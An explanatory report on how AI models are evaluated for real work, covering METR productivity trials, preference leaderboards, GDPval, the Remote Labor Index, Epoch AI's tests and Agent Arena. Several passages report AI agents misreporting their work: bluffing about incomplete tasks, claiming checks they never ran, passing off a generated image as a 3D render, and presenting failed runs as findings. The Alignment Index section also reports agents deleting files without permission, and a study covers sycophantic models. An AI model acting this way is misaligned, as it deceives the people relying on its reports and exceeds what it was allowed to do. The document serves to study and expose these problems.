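METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether developers can tell if AI makes them faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

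The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first round | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
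| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that these estimates don't reliably show by how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

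Meanwhile, the gains people perceive from AI have grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

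These findings suggest that how fast people feel they are working is an unreliable measure of their actual speed, but they are weaker evidence about rankings, because both trials compared working with AI to working without it. If people overestimate every model's help by the same amount, the error cancels out when they compare two models. It would distort a ranking only if people overestimated some models' help much more than others', which the trials were not designed to test.

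### Assigning people to different models

More recent experiments vary the model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025) reported on more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers who each did professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. Arena's ratings also rise from one generation to the next, so over several years the models people prefer also save more time. This is weak support for using the ranking at work, because anything else that improved over those years would show the same pattern.

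The 8% figure also implies that the choice between models of a similar age often matters little. Two models released four months apart would differ by less than 3% on average, or under two minutes on an hour's task.

For some tasks the difference is far larger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost identical chat ratings on Arena in September. METR randomly assigned each person one of the models and eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

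A buyer who went by the chat ratings would have seen no reason to pay twice as much per token for Fable 5. One pilot on one technical task can't show how often this happens, but the result fits the earlier explanation that the models tied because most chat prompts are too easy to separate them.

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) asked people to rate their satisfaction and how much a voice assistant had helped them. They collected 776 ratings from people who were each randomly assigned one of seven assistants and talked with it for ten minutes. In 40% of the conversations, the person had a task to complete, such as booking a flight, and software tracked their progress.

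Satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with people's own ratings of how effectively the assistant had helped them reach their goals. People therefore seem to like the assistants they think are helping, but the same person gave both ratings, so neither is an independent check on the other. The assistants' scores on 40 benchmark tasks, which are independent of those ratings, correlated at 0.85 with average satisfaction, but with only seven assistants, that figure is imprecise. The software could also show people their progress, which may have made them more satisfied with assistants that visibly succeeded. Someone who files an incorrect tax return at work gets no such display. Average satisfaction also varied widely between assistants, from 3.3 to 5.0 out of 6, so the result provides little evidence about close competitors.

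In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions that differed only in the manner they asked for. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one told it to be mildly sycophantic (agreeable and flattering), one told it to be strongly sycophantic, and one left its default manner unchanged. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

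Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three political questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the default. People also found the accurate version less respectful and trusted it less. Extra flattery did not raise the ratings above the default's, perhaps because the default was already very agreeable.

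In a separate experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one version. A language model that didn't know which version had helped rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups. The satisfaction scores came from different people doing different tasks, so the experiments don't establish that people mark the accurate version down for something that makes no measurable difference to their work. The accurate version may also have lost points for sounding cold rather than for disagreeing.

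### Why preference and results can part

One reason is that people often discover errors after they have chosen. Mozannar and colleagues recorded whether accepted suggestions were still in the programmer's code up to a minute later. Programmers accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-7b more often than those from CodeLlama-34b, but the accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b were more likely to remain in the code. A vote at the moment of acceptance would therefore have favoured CodeLlama-7b.

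Other errors never reach the person who chose the answer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work from 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer and reviewers asked for changes to a larger share of it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per developer and incidents all grew several times faster. A developer who voted for the agent would not be counting the time a colleague spent checking its work. Neither source compares the models that developers preferred with the ones they didn't, so they show only that these problems exist.

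A fluent, agreeable answer may also discourage people from checking it. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. In Naveed and Fain's own study, people became less confident in their opinions after 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Someone who has just lost confidence is more likely to look things up, and perhaps less likely to enjoy the conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the support for it so far is only indirect, since the discussions had no right answers and neither finding shows how often people checked what the model told them.

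Results also depend on how well a person can direct the model, which a single exchange barely tests. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, most of them with one of 13 models. Less skilled translators gained four times as much from better models as skilled ones did. Experts and trainees could therefore agree about which model is better and still benefit from it by very different amounts.

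*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 assistants with simulated users who bring the same problem but differ in what they know and how much they reveal. With every assistant, a well-informed and forthcoming user covered more of the relevant questions than a private, hurried novice. The ranking also depended on the measure. Claude Opus came first for performance on the task but fifth for meeting the user's expressed needs, while OpenAI's Astra came third for the task and first for needs. Simulated users can't show what real people would prefer, but the results suggest that an experiment with only one kind of user could lead to choosing the wrong model for another kind.

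### What people go on using

Continued use is another possible test, because customers who keep paying for a model know which one they are using and have probably seen its mistakes.

The best-known public data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *State of AI* (2026) uses records of billions of requests to OpenRouter, each sent to a model the user selected. Switching models is unusually easy because a customer changes one line of text and pays the new model's listed price plus a small fee (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026). By October 2026, OpenRouter was handling 164 trillion tokens a week, and about half of the tokens it could classify were for programming.

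People may use a model heavily because it is cheap, rather than because they think it is the best. Counting tokens can also inflate a model's share when it fails. If a cheap model needs three attempts at a task that an expensive one completes in a single attempt of the same length, the cheap model uses three times as many tokens for the same work. Counting revenue instead favors expensive models. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 handled equal numbers of tokens, Fable 5 would earn two-thirds of their combined revenue because it costs twice as much.

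Habit also affects which model people use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that an average OpenRouter account sends 79% of its tokens to one model. The account's owner may have tested many models and found that one best, or may never have looked for a better one. Changing the line of text that names the model takes seconds, but a company may need weeks to check that its software still works with the new one. Many people never choose a model at all, because an app's developer or their employer has set a default.

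Surveys of existing customers have a related weakness, since dissatisfied users may already have left. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), users rated the three leading chat platforms almost equally, and paying ChatGPT users were no more satisfied than free users. Those who stayed with each platform could be equally satisfied even if the platforms differ.

Experiments can separate some of these influences. *PRISM-X* (2026) had 530 people rank four unnamed models and state the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each, up to $10. This design removes the influence of brand and habit and adds a price, although the payments were hypothetical. METR asked its survey respondents a similar question about AI tools in general, and the median answer implied giving up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of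 the benefit.

People may also keep a tool because it makes their work more pleasant. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. More pleasant work is a good reason to want the tool, and an employer might value it too, but it doesn't show how much more work people get done.

### When satisfaction is the result

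One argument for preference rankings is that many tasks have no correct result to compare with a vote. If someone wants ideas for a birthday party or a poem for a friend, there may be no better measure of success than whether they like what they get. Gan and colleagues apply this view more broadly, treating users' ratings as the "gold standard" for a voice assistant's performance. In their study, participants' overall satisfaction was more closely related to how well they thought the assistant had helped than to how natural it sounded.

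Researchers considered user satisfaction important before public voting sites existed. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) presents a framework that covers social dialogue and inventing metaphors as well as question answering and crosswords. An answer key can be used to score a crossword but is poorly suited to judging a conversation.

The reply is strongest when people vote on answers meant for themselves, but much writing at work is for somebody else. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, participants wrote emails to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They could judge whether an email said what they meant, but whether it got the result they wanted would depend on the recipient.

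## Comparing finished work and agent sessions instead of chat answers

A test that reflects use at work more closely needs a judge other than the user, or a record of what happened after the model answered. Some researchers now ask experts to assess finished work. Arena observes agents while they do tasks for its visitors.

### Experts comparing finished work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, also uses blind comparisons but differs from chat rankings in almost every other way. From each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, OpenAI picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. That gave it 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and software developers.

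According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which take a human expert four to seven hours on average. Other experts and the models both completed the tasks. A third group compared the results without knowing which came from a person, and spent about an hour on each. By contrast, the median programmer who voted inside a code editor took seven seconds.

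Every model's work is compared with the same professional work, so its score has a fixed reference point that an Arena rating lacks. In OpenAI's first results, graders judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to have done work as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

Experts still disagree when they have time to check the work. Pairs of expert graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, while OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the automated grader is "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". Appearance also affected the results. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy and following instructions.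 The overall score doesn't show a buyer which of these strengths led graders to prefer a model's work.

GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that they leave out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients. OpenAI itself wrote that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks".

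*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing fields by their share of the economy. It says many tasks already aren't worth the price of the strongest models, so a test of those models should cover the fields where they will matter most. The paper's benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. An accountancy firm would probably learn more from GDPval, and a chip designer from GDPx.

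### Paid projects in the Remote Labor Index

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Scale AI's report of the first results, the 240 projects span 23 fields and earned the freelancers $143,991 in total. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

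Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the first round used a panel of 40 judges. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). These were mainly cheaper jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or under $300 each, compared with an average of $600 across all the projects.

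Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 21% each.

Arena's chat ratings reflected almost none of this progress. The table lists the index alongside chat ratings from late November 2026. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Projects out of 240 | Arena chat rating |
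|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | about 1503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 1482 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | about 1504 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 1503 |

Some of the rise in the index comes from a better setup. Opus 4.6 ran in an earlier one. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have used up its budget on most projects.

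Even so, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same kind of setup, and Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. This is the clearest sign so far that models that tie in chat can differ greatly at work, at least on long projects that an agent has to finish alone.

Many of the index's projects also involve 3D design, architecture, video or audio, which few offices do. Success rates didn't fall as the time a human needed went up, so a buyer can't assume that an agent will manage the short jobs first. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

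### Why people still have to judge

Because human judges are expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center calibrated it on four earlier agents, for which it matched the average human acceptance rate of about 3%, but it accepted far too much work from newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
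|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use the judge to see which of its models is best, but not to decide whether a model is good enough for a client.

A project to redesign a bathroom shows how the judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to render was a crude, untextured shape. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the model. Agents are still weak at operating such programs, so an agent judge may miss the fake for the same reason that another agent failed at the job.

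A person who glances at the picture and votes would miss it too, so finished work is a better test than a chat answer only if whoever judges it opens the files.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The Remote Labor Index counts a nearly acceptable project as a failure, even if an employee could fix it in ten minutes. For a company whose staff will work alongside the model, the amount left to fix matters as much as the number of perfect results.

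Epoch AI measured this using tasks its own staff do. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking how well agents do them as they improve. The agents failed every task in the first trial. By October 2026, the test had grown to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

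Epoch AI staff graded the results by hand against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

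In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might have found it convincing, but Hong and colleagues knew how such an experiment should work and recognised the mistake.

The 65% average also leaves out some of what models can do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the score could stay level even as staff hand more of their work to models.

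*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November, and again none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong also found that the models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason not to have them grade the work.

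A 17-point gap is large enough to affect a purchase, but it comes from a handful of tasks at one organisation. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, a single task on which one model scored 100% and the other zero would create a 9-point gap. On GDPx, which Kan and colleagues also ran in November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Two careful tests of professional work, published nine days apart, therefore put different models ahead. Buyers can't reliably choose a model just by switching from a chat leaderboard to a work leaderboard and picking the one at the top.

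### Agent Arena's five signals

Arena has enough visitors to test agents on far more tasks than Epoch AI's staff could grade. In its Agent Mode, a visitor gives a task to an agent that can write files, search the web and run commands on a computer. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on these sessions.

In an agent session, a visitor works with one agent, and Arena looks for signs of how the work went instead of using pairwise votes. It began with five signals (Arena, 2026).

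| Signal | What counted in the agent's favour at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The visitor's last click on the task was "approve" | Visitor |
| Praise against complaint | The visitor's messages contained more praise than complaints | Visitor |
| Response to corrections | The visitor accepted the fix after pointing out a mistake | Visitor |
| Recovery from command errors | The agent needed few further attempts after a failed command | Computer |
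| Invented tools | The agent never tried to use a tool that didn't exist | Computer |

Agent Arena reduces the role of preference, but three of its original five signals depend on the visitor's reaction. Arena calculates a separate ranking for each signal and averages the results, so opinion made up 60% of the headline score.

The average can also hide differences that matter. Suppose one agent succeeds 10 points more often than usual but is also 10 points more likely to invent a tool, and another is typical on both. If they match on the other three signals, they get the same overall score. With the separate rankings, a company that supervises its agents closely might choose the first, while one that leaves them running overnight might choose the second.

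### Repairing the signals

Two of the signals turned out to reward agents for making mistakes. The original score for corrections covered only what happened after a visitor complained. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine scored 90%, while one that made two and fixed one scored 50%, even though its visitor had fewer problems to point out. On 30 September, Arena began scoring every agent turn it can judge, so that getting something right the first time also counts.

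The score for command errors had a similar flaw. It measured how quickly an agent recovered from errors, so an agent that never made one got no credit for avoiding them. The simple rules used to detect errors also counted some searches that returned nothing as failures and missed other errors. Since 12 October, Arena has counted failures per command, using a language model to identify them. Many agents' ranks changed as a result.

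Arena revised the method again on 18 November, updating the signals and their definitions and introducing the Agent Arena Index. Announcing such changes is good practice, but three revisions in eight weeks make it hard to compare an agent's score from the summer with one from December. If a score rises, a buyer first has to find out whether Arena recalculated the earlier score under the new rules.

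### Random assignment and estimated gains

Arena assigns a model to each session at random. If visitors chose the model themselves, people with the hardest jobs might pick the one with the best reputation, lowering its success rate. With enough sessions, random assignment gives every model a similar mix of easy and hard jobs and of patient and impatient visitors, so a difference in results is an effect of the model. Researchers call this a treatment effect, as in a medical trial that assigns patients to drugs at random.

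For each signal, Arena estimates

gain of a model = average result with that model − average result for the pool

The pool average is typically the result the site would get if it used every model equally often. Suppose visitors approve 62% of tasks with model A, 50% with B and 38% with C. The pool average is then 50%, so A's gain is 12 percentage points.

The site may use some models more than others. If A ran half the sessions, and B and C a quarter each, the plain average would be 53% and A's gain would appear to be only 9 points. Arena corrects for this with weights, much as it does for unequal pairings in chat. It counts each of A's sessions as two-thirds of a session and each of the others as one and a third, which brings the average back to 50%.

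After 1,000 rated tasks, A's success rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 3 points. A gain of 12 points is therefore clear, but two models with gains of 12 and 11 points are effectively tied.

A model's gain, like a chat rating, depends on the other models in the pool. If a better model with a success rate of 56% replaces C, the pool average rises to 56% and A's gain falls to 6 points, though A still succeeds just as often. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so the leaderboard reflects current models and tasks. A company that wants to know how often an agent will finish a job needs the success rate itself.

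Randomly assigning visitors to agents doesn't correct for missing feedback. Suppose agents A and B each complete 50 of 100 tasks, and 40 satisfied visitors approve each agent's work. Each agent also has 50 disappointed visitors, but only 10 of A's click "disapprove", compared with 40 of B's, perhaps because A apologises politely and the rest leave without clicking. Among the tasks with a click, A has a success rate of 80% and B has 50%, even though the agents are equally good at the job.

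The same design can test other parts of an agent, such as its instructions or its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. At launch, Arena varied only the main model. *HarnessTax*, a separate Arena study published in September, tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. An agent's place on the leaderboard may therefore not show what the agent would cost in a company's own software.

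### Whose work the sessions represent

Arena describes its visitors as people "doing their jobs", and their requests are much closer to work than a prompt like "hi there". Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch.

| Type of task | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and looking things up | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Images and video | 10.2% |
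| Creating documents | 9.1% |
| Fixing code | 8.9% |

These sessions involved work that could not happen in a battle between two short answers. The average session included about 16 tool uses, and visitors downloaded more than 50,000 files that week. The largest projects included an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a system for financial research. Most people began by handing over a whole job instead of asking for advice, then took back some control after seeing the first result.

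However, a realistic task isn't necessarily part of someone's job. An agent might receive much the same request from a person building a film watchlist for fun as from one building a spreadsheet for an employer. About a quarter of the sessions used no tools, so they are hard to distinguish from ordinary chat.

Arena's visitors are also self-selected. People whose employers already pay for an agent have less reason to use a free public site, and people with confidential files have good reason to avoid it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for Arena's visitors but doesn't make them more like the people who stay away, so the best agent for them could be second best for a hospital's billing department.

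Arena has since narrowed some of these gaps. In August it added separate rankings by type of task, as well as the cost of each task, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The cost per task is useful because some models with low list prices take more steps or need more messages before the visitor is satisfied. Since late October, visitors who are willing to share their material have also been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and other everyday tools, so an agent can work with what a job involves.

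### When people approve unfinished work

A payroll clerk might ask an agent to prepare the month's payments and check the totals against the bank statement. The agent may calculate the payments, skip the check and report that everything matches. If the clerk, who delegated the job to save time, then clicks "approve", Arena records a confirmed success.

Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a request that has several parts, and when they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. It also found less frequent cases of "bluffing", in which an agent presents incomplete work as complete when it could have pointed out the gap.

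Bluffing can put an agent above one that completes more tasks. Suppose an honest agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and admits to the other 40 failures, while a second agent completes 55 and hides 15 of its failures. If visitors believe what they read, the honest agent gets 60 approvals and the second gets 70. The second agent may also get more praise and fewer corrections. The computer's signals wouldn't reveal the bluffing, because skipped checks produce no errors.

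In October, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard, the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It measures actions the user didn't authorise, false attribution and deceptive completion. Newer generations of models did better, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. But Arena reports that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't made.

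These cases show that a visitor's approval can be weaker evidence of good work than it seems, but not how often visitors approved false reports. A buyer choosing an agent for unsupervised work should look at the Alignment Index as well as the main ranking. Someone at the company also needs to check a sample of the tasks staff have approved, because otherwise nobody will look at them again.

### Asking people what they were trying to do

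An approval button can't record what the person wanted. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that collects this through a short form. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user enters the purpose, what happened, a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 and a link to the conversation.

They tried it for two weeks with 26 college students, who submitted 206 reports. In 194 of these, the conversation could still be opened. Two researchers read each conversation alongside the student's notes and recorded a failure only if the student's own comments or rating indicated that the goal hadn't been met.

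Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed. Failed conversations still averaged 3.02, just above the middle of the scale. Those with factual errors averaged 3.57, perhaps because students noticed only some of the errors. One student called a conversation helpful and gave it a 4, which would count as a success by rating alone, but had sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that about a tenth of the conversation was inaccurate.

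Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. This is probably because people write again when the first answer didn't help, and because difficult jobs need more messages, rather than because longer conversations cause failure. A long conversation is therefore not a reliable sign that someone is enjoying the model.

Ojewale and colleagues intended the pilot as a test of the tool. It can't rank models because everyone used ChatGPT. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower, and errors they didn't notice are missing from the results. A company could improve on this by randomly assigning staff to different models, asking them to state their goal before they start, and having a colleague check some of the work.

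### What each method costs

The methods that rely least on the user's opinion need the most expert time.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Speed | Independence from the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat voting | Visitors' own prompts, mostly short and without files | Low per vote | Days for a new model | None |
| GDPval | Professional tasks with complete instructions | High, with about an hour of expert time per comparison | Slow | High, though experts have tastes too |
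| Remote Labor Index | Projects that clients paid for, many in design and media | High, for both computing and judges | Slow | High |
| Epoch AI's test | One employer's regular tasks | Staff time for every result | Slow, but with few tasks | High, since staff grade against set criteria |
| Agent Arena | Visitors' own jobs, with tools and files | Computing for long sessions, but free feedback | Continuous | Partial |
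| MonitrLLM | Users' own tasks in a product they already use | Low for reports, higher for reading them | Two weeks in the pilot | Low, but it separates the goal from satisfaction |

Testing finished work can cost far more than testing chat answers. Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index could cost up to $36,000 in computing under the limit of $150 per project, not including judging. Arena-Hard, the automated chat test from 2024, cost about $25 per model.

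Although a small office can't repeat the Remote Labor Index, it can copy Epoch AI's approach. For example, it could give two agents the same old payroll records, remove the agents' names from the results and ask the accountant who normally checks the payroll to grade both. Ten such tasks wouldn't show which of two nearly equal agents is better, but they could reveal an agent that regularly claims to have checked the totals when it hasn't.
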